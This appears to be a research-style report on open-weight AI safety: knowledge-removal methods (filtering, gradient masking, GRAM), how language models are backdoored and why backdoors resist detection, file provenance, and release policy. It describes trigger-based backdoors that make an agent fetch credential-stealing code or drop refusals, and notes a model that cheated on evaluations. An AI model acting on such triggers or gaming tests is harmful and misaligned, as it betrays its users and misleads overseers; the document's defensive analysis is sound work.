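Shilov and colleagues' version, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of the model for the dangerous subject and treats three kinds of text differently.

| Text | While the model predicts | Weights that learn |
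|---|---|---|
| Labelled dangerous | All weights are active | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled safe | The reserved weights are set to zero | Only the others |
| Unlabelled | All weights are active | All |

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. The model keeps most of its other abilities because it was already trained on the safe text without using those weights.

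The method still works when some dangerous documents are unlabelled, because the reserved weights come to specialise in the dangerous subject. Training on an unlabelled document about that subject then mostly adjusts those weights. Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish standing in for the dangerous subject. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label. After the researchers removed the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as if it had been trained normally on about 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

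They also trained a 254-million-weight model on Wikipedia, removed its biology knowledge in several ways, and measured how much biology text it then needed to match an ordinary model.

| Method | Biology text needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science | 92 million tokens |
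| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

Gradient masking lasted as long as the strict filter and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects, but the model needed about 5% more computation to reach the same level of general knowledge. The models were too small to test for dangerous abilities, so the results only measure how well they predicted text.

### GRAM

In July 2026 the company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, published a method that turns the reserved weights into removable parts. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call it GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. They add a small module to every layer of the model for each dangerous subject. If h is the input to one of these expanded layers, its output is

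E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h).

E₁ is the core, which is always active, and the other terms are modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off.

When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module learns from every virology batch, but the core learns from only some of them (half in the main test with real documents). Raising this share makes the complete model better at virology but leaves more virology knowledge in the core. When the model trains on general text, the core learns, and the training program sometimes switches on a random module so that the core works with or without it.

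Before publishing the weights, the developer deletes the modules for the dangerous subjects. If it only switched them off, anyone with the weights could turn them back on.

In their main test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on general text, with a separate module each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module can be on or off, so one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations, while filtering the training data would take 16 runs to produce them all. The main comparison covered the five configurations with at most one module on, and another test had all four on.

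Roland and colleagues measure how much knowledge of a topic remains after deletion with a compute ratio, s/S. S is the number of steps in an ordinary model's full training run, and s is the step at which that model predicted the topic as well as the model under test. In an early test on children's stories, the ratio for one deleted topic was 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering. The ratio doesn't fall to zero because a model trained without stories on a topic still learns English from the other stories. On the real documents too, GRAM removed knowledge about as well as filtering, and it produced the five configurations with a fifth of the computation.

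GRAM had its clearest advantage when the researchers removed half the labels. The average ratio for deleted subjects was then 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, which treated the unlabelled documents as safe. But they removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier might repeatedly miss the same kind of document, such as papers in a language it handles badly. Roland and colleagues say they still need to study such errors.

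They also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The larger the filtered model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the deleted subjects. This widening gap is encouraging, but larger filtered models still did better on those subjects than smaller ones, and the danger depends on what a model can do, not on how it compares with an unfiltered one. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

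Roland and colleagues tested relearning only briefly, retraining each model on 512 passages of the deleted subject. That is about half a million tokens, compared with 305 million in Deep Ignorance. GRAM resisted this retraining about as well as filtering did, but the retraining mostly reversed the effects of an unlearning method. They expect that an attacker with much more data could partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models.

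Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary. The company hasn't used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. All the tests measured how well the models predict text rather than how well they perform dangerous tasks. Nobody yet knows how the later training that turns a model into an assistant would affect the separation.

One reader asked whether removing knowledge will still help once models can work out what is missing. A reply under Roland and colleagues' post argued that it will, because an attacker would have to give the model a lot of material, and the developer could notice this. But the developer could notice only if the model is hosted, since it can't see what people type when they run the weights themselves.

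### Choosing between filtering and GRAM

| | Filtering | GRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one reduced model | Under 1% extra computation in Deep Ignorance | About the same computation as ordinary training, but a more complicated process |
| Cost of several versions | A full training run for each | One training run for all |
| Dangerous text without a label | The whole model learns from it | Much of the learning goes into the module |
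| Largest language model tested | 6.9 billion weights | 5 billion weights |
| Longest relearning test | About 305 million tokens | About half a million tokens |
| Use in practice | Several developers report filtering but give few details | None in Anthropic's production models |

A developer who wants to publish a single model should probably use filtering, which is simpler and better tested. GRAM makes more sense for a developer who also wants to offer the full model to trusted users.

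The developer then has to keep the deleted module secret. Anyone who obtained it could probably attach it to the public weights and restore the missing knowledge without any training. Like Kerckhoffs's codebook, it couldn't be taken back once leaked. Filtering doesn't create a module that could leak.

Roland and colleagues also tested an intermediate approach, in which the developer trains a filtered model and then trains small add-ons, called adapters, on the dangerous subjects. The adapters did about as well as GRAM in the main tests, but worse when several were on at once or when half the labels were missing.

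### Why filtering seemed to do little in gpt-oss

The best-known attempt to use filtering in a real release is less encouraging. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss and also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. To test the effect of the cut, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without the cut. They trained both models not to refuse, using the same data. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse than o4-mini on biology, but it did about as well as its general ability would predict.

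Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering had not brought easy improvements and that attackers might not gain much from training gpt-oss on more biology. An outside test reported in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) fits their finding. On WMDP-Bio, gpt-oss-120b scored 86.3% and Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 86.4%. That comparison isn't controlled either, because the two models differ in much more than their biology data.

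These results are consistent with Deep Ignorance, because a model can still learn a fact from the remaining half of a dataset unless nearly every document on the subject is removed. But the results do show that a developer's claim to have filtered its training data means little. EleutherAI notes that developers who report filtering don't say how they did it, how much they removed or what effect it had.

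The models in the two experiments also differ greatly in ability. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, so the filter had less knowledge to remove than it would in a model that scores 86%. A stronger model might also infer more of the filtered material from the ordinary biology in its training data. Training two models as capable as gpt-oss, one with a strict filter and one without, would test this, but few organisations could afford it.

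### Why hacking skill is harder to leave out

Filtering works best when dangerous knowledge is confined to a small set of documents that a classifier can recognise. That may be true of some facts about viruses, but it is much less true of breaking into computers. Finding the 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, as Claude Mythos Preview did, takes the same understanding of the code that a maintainer needs to fix it. A filter that removed every document about hacking would leave most of this skill in place. Eliminating the skill would require removing so much code from the training data that it would ruin the model's ability to program.

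Fraud presents the same problem, because a model that can write invoices for an accounting firm can also write false ones for a fraudster.

Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. GRAM's cybersecurity module does not rule this out. The module was trained on cybersecurity research papers, while the core was trained on ordinary code in every language except Lisp. Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted cybersecurity papers without the module, but did not test whether it could still find a bug in a program. The Lisp module shows that GRAM can isolate a programming language, but a language is much easier to recognise in a document than the ability to find mistakes.

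A developer could still leave out collections of malicious software and working exploits for particular bugs. This might slow down an unskilled attacker, but a model that programs well could write some of them itself or use examples from the web.

Ordinary retraining could also bring back hacking skills. Wallace and colleagues warn that training a model for legitimate cybersecurity work can produce dangerous abilities as a by-product.

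## How can a user check that a downloaded model is sound?

Even if a developer chooses its training data carefully, the accounting firm may download a copy that someone has altered. The developer may also have hidden something in the original, or trained it on text that a stranger had planted. With every weight on its own server, the firm can find out a good deal about where the file came from, but much less about how the model will behave.

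### Why nobody can read a backdoor in the weights

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the person who planted it, such as a rare phrase or a customer's name. A reviewer could find a backdoor in a harness as a line of code, but a backdoor in a model is a slight change to millions of numbers that the model also uses for other tasks.

*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, a Qwen coding model that the post's author retrained to insert a certain string into the code it writes. The author plotted the difference between the altered and original weights, but the plot showed nothing a person could interpret. Analysts can decompile malicious software into readable code, but they have no such method for weights.

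Testing is unlikely to find the trigger by luck. If the firm tried every pair of words from a list of 10,000, it would need 100 million tests, which would take more than three years at one a second. Four-word phrases would take 100 million times as long. The trigger may not even be a phrase. The security company AISLE planted a backdoor in five open-weight models. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* explains that a model can learn to react to a concept it recognises from many small cues, in which case a tester has no particular words to search for.

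### How little a backdoor costs

ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published in October 2026, describes how researchers retrained a Qwen model with about 7 billion weights for less than $50, using a public dataset and one rented graphics processor. They then ran it in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In all 50 tests with a trigger, the model asked the agent to download and run a program that stole passwords and keys from the project. It behaved correctly in all 50 tests without the trigger. The weights contained only the program's web address, so whoever controlled that address could put a different program there months later without retraining the model.

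On a smaller model, altering 15 of 1,500 training examples made the backdoor work 75% to 98% of the time, with almost no effect on ordinary tasks. ProjectDiscovery, which sells security products, ran these tests itself, but the result fits other similar demonstrations.

In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) hid a backdoor in a much larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, by changing 0.019% of its 176 billion weights. Like some other new models, it stores part of what it has learned in a large table. The model looks up entries for short sequences of words, and a gate controls how much of each entry enters its internal activity. The researchers changed only the 32.8 million weights that process and gate the entries, and left the table and the rest of the network unchanged.

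The trigger switched off the model's refusals. On one set of harmful requests, the altered model complied 0.9% of the time without the trigger and 47.8% with it. A separate copy, trained for another set of harmful requests, complied 0% of the time without the trigger and 64.0% with it. That copy answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original model, a difference that chance could easily explain.

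Someone who wants an unrestricted model for private use doesn't need this backdoor, because they can remove the refusals directly. The backdoor is more dangerous for a company that hosts the model for others, since an outsider who knows the trigger could get harmful answers from the company's server.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools might detect these backdoors. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some models can contain backdoors that no practical tool can detect, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

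In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier, in this case a program that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly plans to sell applicants small changes to their forms, such as different last digits in the loan amount, that guarantee approval. Let +1 stand for approval and −1 for rejection. The company delivers a classifier h and keeps a key k, which lets it turn any application x into a very similar one, x′, with

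h(x′) = −h(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell h from an honestly trained classifier noticeably better than by guessing.

Goldwasser and colleagues first showed how to add a backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures. Only the holder of a private key can feasibly compute a signature for a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. When the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the company wants.

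Without the private key, the bank can't feasibly find even one application on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The company's backdoor meets Kerckhoffs's standard because the bank could know exactly how it works and still be unable to trigger it. An expert who examined the network might notice the checker, though, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it.

To hide a backdoor even from someone who has all the weights, they used a simpler network, whose answer is the sign of

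w₁cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘcos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ)).

Each g is a list of weights, and g·x is the sum of the numbers in the application, each multiplied by its matching weight. An honest trainer draws the g's at random and trains only the w's. A dishonest one draws each g so that g·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an application then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, this flips the sign of every term and therefore of the answer.

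The g's look like ordinary random numbers to anyone without k. Spotting the pattern would require solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that is hard enough for cryptographers to base encryption on. The company can use the bank's own data and follow the training procedure exactly, as long as it controls the random numbers.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem means that no scanner can clear every model, but scanners may still catch the backdoors people actually plant. The hidden version covers classifiers with a single hidden layer, in which training never changes the g's. Developers of language models also start from random weights, but they then adjust those weights through many layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept. ProjectDiscovery and Fogel's team made their backdoors by ordinary retraining, with no proof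 that the backdoors are hard to detect.

The hidden backdoor also has a practical weakness, because anyone who sees the same application before and after the change can recover k by subtracting one from the other.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) identifies several properties of backdoors in language models, as groundwork for a scanner that could check many models. If such a scanner works, it will be worth running because many attackers will use standard methods. But a clean result wouldn't rule out a backdoor designed to evade the scanner, and under Kerckhoffs's principle the firm should assume that attackers know how the scanner works.

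The firm could also retrain the model a little to try to damage any backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rebuild any neural network so that ordinary retraining doesn't change it, while keeping its answers the same and its size similar. A user would probably notice that retraining had no effect, but a subtler attacker might protect only the backdoor. They also propose adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers. This neutralises a backdoor that depends on a small change to the input, provided the user knows roughly how large that change can be.

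### Hashes and signatures

Since the firm can't rule out a backdoor by studying the weights, it should first check that nobody has altered them since the developer published them. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, called a hash. Changing one weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to make two files with the same hash. If the hash of the firm's download matches the one the developer published, the firm has the developer's exact file.

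However, the firm has to get the hash from the developer, because an impostor can publish a correct hash of a malicious file. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes such an impostor. OpenAI had released openai/privacy-filter, a model for removing personal details from text. Someone copied its description to a page called Open-OSS/privacy-filter and added a program that stole data from Windows computers. The fake reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated the count.

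A digital signature connects the hash to a publisher. The developer signs a list of the hashes of all the model's files, and the firm checks the list with the developer's public key. If the check succeeds, somebody with the developer's private key approved exactly these files. The firm still has to know whose key it is using, since Open-OSS could have signed its own files with its own key. TrendAI's *Exploiting trust in open source AI* proposes that sites that host models enforce signing. That would help most if the sites also verified who owned each key.

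A check has to cover every part of the download. Fogel and colleagues built a checker that accepted the original Qwen model and rejected their altered one, but checking only the memory table would have passed both. In earlier work, they hid a backdoor in a chat template, a small file that arranges the conversation into a prompt, without changing any weights.

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies that run open-weight models to do this kind of check first, in joint guidance that Scovetta (2026) announced in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the guidance is to "establish provenance before behavior", because testing how a file behaves can't establish which file it is. If a model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk.

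A valid signature doesn't show that the model is safe. Arghire (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US Contractor* that code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to be hackable when the request came from a US defence contractor. Alibaba's signature on the model would be valid whether or not it intended this. The signature on an old version also stays valid after the developer finds a serious fault in that version. Anyone who steals the private key can sign anything, though the developer can then replace the key and users can stop accepting signatures made with the old one.

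A more common problem is that altered and compressed copies have different weights, so they can't match the original developer's hash, and the firm has to trust whoever made them. For a compressed copy, the firm can avoid this by downloading the signed original and compressing it on its own machine. For an abliterated model, it would have to repeat the edit itself.

### Files that can run code

Loading some model files can let an attacker take over the computer before the model produces any output. Developers have often distributed weights in Pickle, a data storage format for the programming language Python. A Pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the data, and these can include running any program. Help Net Security reports that attackers have hidden malicious programs in such files. It quotes researchers at F5 Labs, part of a network security company, who warn against relying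 on a hosting site's scans to catch them.

Safetensors, a newer format, holds only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so a program that loads a Safetensors file doesn't follow any instructions from it. This removes one way of attacking the computer but has no effect on a backdoor in the weights. ProjectDiscovery's model could do the same damage from a Safetensors file, because the harmful command is in the text the model produces and the agent runs that command.

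The format wouldn't have helped victims of the fake OpenAI page either. Its instructions told users to run a script that came with the model, and the script contained the malicious code. The firm should therefore load the weights with software it already trusts and treat any accompanying program as untrusted code. If it has to run one, it can use a sandbox with no access to the network or clients' files.

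### Records of how someone built the model

A build record is a signed list of the inputs used to make a file and the output that resulted. For a compressed model, it would give the hash of the original weights, the exact version of the compression program, its settings and the hash of the compressed file. Someone else can then repeat the compression and check whether they get the same file, provided the program always gives the same output for the same input.

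A build record is only a signed claim if nobody can repeat the step it describes. For the original training run, the record could list the dataset, code and settings, but a developer could list a clean dataset and train on another. Casper and colleagues say that proving how a developer trained a model is still an unsolved problem. The record may still discourage lying, because the signature makes it hard for the developer to deny having made the claim.

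### Published data and repeated training

Most open-weight models come without their training data, so outsiders can't search it for the source of a suspicious answer. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data, code, settings and many intermediate copies of the weights for its OLMo models. A researcher who finds odd behaviour in OLMo can search the data for text that might have caused it and check which intermediate copy first showed it.

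Searching the training data for an unnoticed backdoor is much harder. A few poisoned documents may look harmless, and a developer who collects text from the web can include them by accident. ProjectDiscovery cites an Anthropic finding that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays roughly constant as models grow. Larger models usually train on more text, so the poisoned examples make up a smaller share of what a reviewer has to search.

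Published data also prove nothing about the weights unless someone checks that training on them produces those weights. The cost of doing so is easy to estimate. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token, so a model with 7 billion weights and 4 trillion tokens needs

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²³ operations.

A graphics processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 117,000 hours. At $2 an hour, that costs roughly $230,000, which is more than the accounting firm will pay to check a mail assistant.

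Users can divide the work of checking a training run if the developer publishes intermediate copies of the model. With 1,000 evenly spaced copies, anyone can spend about $230 to train from one copy for a thousandth of the run and compare the result with the next copy. If the developer cheated in a single stretch, a user who checks ten stretches has a 1% chance of including it, but a thousand users who each check a different stretch would cover the whole run. This form of the many-eyes argument could work for weights if enough people took part and shared their results.

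The comparison can't be exact. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition affects the total. For example, with three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Thousands of processors working in parallel may add in a different order each time, so the checker has to allow small differences. A dishonest developer could try to fit a backdoor within those differences.

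The random numbers used in training also need checking. In Goldwasser and colleagues' example, the company used clean data and followed the training procedure correctly, but it rigged the random numbers, so repeating the run with the same numbers would reproduce the backdoor. They suggest that the checker could supply the random numbers, or that several parties could generate them together so that no one party controls them. An outsider can't do either once training is finished, but a developer could commit to such a procedure beforehand.

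| What the firm wants to know | Open-weight model | Fully open model such as OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the developer's file? | A signature can confirm it | A signature can confirm it |
| Did the training data contain planted text? | Outsiders can't look | Anyone can search, but may not recognise it |
| Did the stated training produce these weights? | Outsiders can't repeat it | Outsiders can repeat parts of it, within a margin of error |
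| Is there a backdoor? | Tests may find one but can't rule one out | The same, with more evidence to investigate |

The firm gains from OLMo's openness mainly if other people examine the training data, since a published dataset that nobody has searched gives little protection. OLMo may also be worse at the firm's work than a model with secret training data. For a mail assistant with narrow permissions, a more capable open-weight model would be a reasonable choice. A government department that plans to build many systems on one model has more reason to prefer a fully open one and pay for some of the checking.

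### Testing the file after confirming its origin

The firm still has to test how the model behaves, partly because few developers supply enough evidence. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation practices the paper proposed, and most met none.

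Shared tests may make checking a model easier. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that in December 2026 NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a free set of tests that uses the list of risks from the October guidance. Public tests are convenient for honest developers, but someone who plants a backdoor can also run them and adjust the model until it passes.

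The firm can add private tests based on its own work. For example, it could give the model the same invoice under different client names and look for differences in the answers. This might reveal a problem like the one Arghire describes, which needs no secret phrase. The test would miss a backdoor that reacts to a name or date the firm didn't try.

The firm should record the hash of the file it tested and have the server check the file against that hash whenever the model loads, since an intruder could replace the file after testing. Help Net Security adds that the guidance recommends watching for new variants and newly reported faults after deployment, and keeping filters and access limits that a company can change faster than a developer can retrain a model. Access limits matter even when every signature is valid. ProjectDiscovery's backdoor could steal credentials only because the agent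 had permission to run commands and reach the internet.

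## How should these practices shape the decision to release code and weights?

The accounting firm can check a downloaded model only against what its developer chose to publish. That choice involves several decisions, although people usually describe it as open or closed. A developer can publish a harness and keep the weights on its own servers, or publish the weights and keep the training data private. Some of these decisions are much easier to correct later than others.

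### One decision for each part

Nobody can recall a published file, but an old copy isn't always dangerous. An attacker's copy of a harness loses most of its value once the firm using that harness installs a repaired version, whereas an old copy of a model stays just as capable. In the table below, publication counts as reversible if the people at risk can make the published copy harmless.

| Part | Who gains from publication | Reversible? | Safeguard that remains |
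|---|---|---|---|
| Harness code | Operators and outside reviewers, but also attackers looking for bugs | Mostly, if maintainers release fixes and operators install them | Each operator's credentials and permissions |
| Policies and proofs | Users who want to check what the harness enforces | Yes, each operator can change its policy | The harness enforces the rules even on people who have read them |
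| Filters | Operators who can't build their own, but also attackers who want to practise | Partly, operators can change the settings or the filter | Permissions outside the filter |
| Test results | Buyers, other developers and regulators | No, but scores help attackers much less than working attacks do | Repairs made before publication |
| Training data | Researchers looking for planted text, and anyone training a model | No | Only the removal of dangerous documents beforehand |
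| Weights | Businesses, researchers and defenders, but also criminals | No | Other people's defences, and whatever the model never learned |

Publishing one part of an AI system can weaken the protection of another. A developer that has filtered dangerous biology out of its training data may want to list the deleted documents so that others can check its work. But an attacker could use that list to retrain the model on those documents, and O'Brien and colleagues thought that finding suitable documents might be the attacker's biggest obstacle. Even the filter's code could help an attacker, who could run it over a public archive of the web to find similar documents. The developer could instead publish the documents it kept and let a few outside reviewers examine the deleted ones.

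It also makes sense to publish the parts in order, starting with those the developer can still correct. If the developer publishes test results before releasing the weights, an outsider who spots a serious fault can still affect the release. Closing something after publication achieves less. When Cal.com closed its code, it could protect only what it hadn't already published.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds to what would have happened anyway:

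marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

Many free models can already write a convincing fake invoice, so releasing another of the same quality adds almost no risk, even if people use it to write thousands of them. Releasing the first model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus would add a great deal of risk, even if very few people tried to make one.

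The effect of releasing weights depends on what would otherwise be available. If the alternative is a hosted version of the same model, the effect depends on how much misuse the hosting prevents. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, seems to have had few safeguards to lose. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety non-profit SaferAI found that the model refused none of the tasks it was set in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Publishing the weights of such a model removes no refusals on those tasks, but it does remove the host's ability to watch for misuse and close accounts.

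GLM-5.2 may still refuse some requests despite SaferAI's result. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did and that its safeguards allowed help with developing exploits. Better refusals would have stopped some casual users, but a determined user with the weights could have removed them cheaply. The refusal score is therefore better evidence of how carefully Z.ai prepared the model than of the worst that someone could do with it.

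CAISI also measured how easily planted text in emails, calendar entries and documents could hijack an agent running on GLM-5.2. The model appeared more resistant than other Chinese open-weight models but less resistant than American closed ones. This result is relevant to the accounting firm's choice of model for its assistant, but not to what a criminal could do with a private copy.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

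Marginal risk also depends on how soon someone else will publish an equally capable model. The best measurements of this delay are for hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two recent open-weight models with earlier closed ones on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a single flaw, giving each model five attempts per task. It also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that the model has to break into step by step. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

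| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model that did about as well | Time between the two releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time. For models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap seems to have narrowed.

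The institute made little effort to elicit the open models' best performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The ranges had no active defenders, so a high score doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded network. The results also apply only to hacking. The open models were cheaper to run. A full attempt at a range cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so someone using DeepSeek could make about 70 attempts for the price of one with Claude.

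The institute warned that future open models might not match the jump in ability that Claude Mythos Preview made in April 2026. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and the evidence on whether it has caught up is mixed. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits on its own. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports Z.ai's own results. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding and confirming vulnerabilities, slightly ahead of Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on hardened software, it scored 54.4%, far behind Mythos 5 at 78.0%.

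An outside test also put GLM-5.3 ahead of other open models but behind the leaders. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that the model violated its instructions in separate evaluations.

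A single benchmark score can hide the most important difference between models. In tests by CAISI, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July, scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2. But the benchmark gives credit for milestones on the way to an exploit, and Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious one, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, reached it on an average of 20 tasks. A developer who looked only at the percentage might greatly overestimate what a criminal could do with Kimi K3.

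A lag of four to seven months gives defenders some time to use the best closed models before attackers have equally good open ones. For open-source software that time is already too short, since most of the bugs Anthropic had reported to maintainers by late May still had no known fix in November.

### What "someone else will publish it soon" proves

Developers sometimes argue that withholding a model is pointless because a competitor will soon publish one like it. Suppose that publishing now does good worth b a month and harm worth h a month, and that an equivalent model will come out in L months whatever this developer does. The net effect of publishing now is

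L × (b − h).

A short lag makes a mistaken decision less serious, but if h is greater than b, the competitor's plans still don't give the developer a reason to publish.

In practice, b and h change during the wait. A model that finds bugs does less harm once maintainers have patched the bugs it can find, so h may fall below b within months. The harm from a model that helps make biological weapons falls much more slowly, because vaccines and stockpiles take years to produce. L isn't fixed either, since one developer's release can help its competitors and make their next release look like a smaller step. Worst-case tests that compare each model only with earlier releases have the same problem.

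### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July 2026 more than 200 companies and other organisations signed a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Hugging Face were among them. Much of the letter is about competition, cost and customers' control over their own data, but it also makes a case that open weights improve safety:

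- Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to detect and rehearse attacks.
- Many researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, whereas a closed one can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect.
- If everyone relies on a few closed models, each of them becomes a single point of failure.

The signatories accept that developers cannot control weights after publishing them and that altered copies are hard to trace. They oppose a ban and want protections against "real and demonstrated harms" instead of an assumption that closed systems are safer.

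The argument about scrutiny is based on a comparison with open-source software, but the comparison is limited because a developer's fix to a model does not change a criminal's copy. The argument about single failures is stronger for a user like the accounting firm, which can keep using its own copy if a provider goes bankrupt or changes the model. That is a good reason for the firm to want open weights, but it does not address misuse by others.

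Anthropic, which didn't sign, replied within days that it had never advocated a ban. It called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It supported limits on selling advanced chips to China and action against large-scale distillation (training one model on another's answers). It also wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. To be effective, the tests would have to be worldwide and include China.

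Anthropic agreed with the letter about access and competition but doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Its main example was biology. It feared that a capable model could help someone use widely available materials to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while organising a defence would take years. It said that testing should settle such questions.

Both sides have a commercial interest, since Anthropic's models are closed and many of the signatories sell chips or cloud services to people who run open ones. They agree on more than their public quarrel suggested, as both want red-team testing and neither wants a ban. They disagree over whether a government should be able to delay a release before anyone has shown harm from it. Anthropic doesn't say in its reply what should happen to an open model that fails its test. If the developer may not publish it, mandatory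 testing amounts to a ban on open models above some level of ability.

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so support for harmless open models may soon exclude the best ones. Its author is neutral and would rather wait than campaign for restrictions. He expects criminals to do limited damage first and governments to act afterwards. He admits that biological attacks may be so rare, and AI progress so fast, that no small attack comes first as a warning.

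Another problem with waiting is that a law passed after the first attack can stop new releases, but people will still have the weights that developers published before it. Waiting is therefore fairly safe only if the models already in circulation can't do very serious harm, even after the people who hold them have spent years improving them. This may be true for most crime, where one attack does limited damage, but it is much harder to be confident that it is true for biological attacks.

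### What happened at Hugging Face

The letter's claim about defence had its first well-documented test a week before the letter appeared. In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's servers. The agents then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

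To work out what had happened, the company had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions, many of them containing real attack commands. It first sent the material to leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reconstructed the attack in hours, a job that would normally have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

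This is good evidence that open weights can help a defender in an emergency. The software developer Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms security. But it is only one case, and Hugging Face wrote that it was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to choose and vet a capable model before they need one. A hosted service that had checked the company's identity in advance could also have removed the block, although the company would still have had to send its credentials to someone else. Because GLM-5.2 was already public and good enough for the job, the incident doesn't show that defenders would benefit from the release of a more dangerous model.

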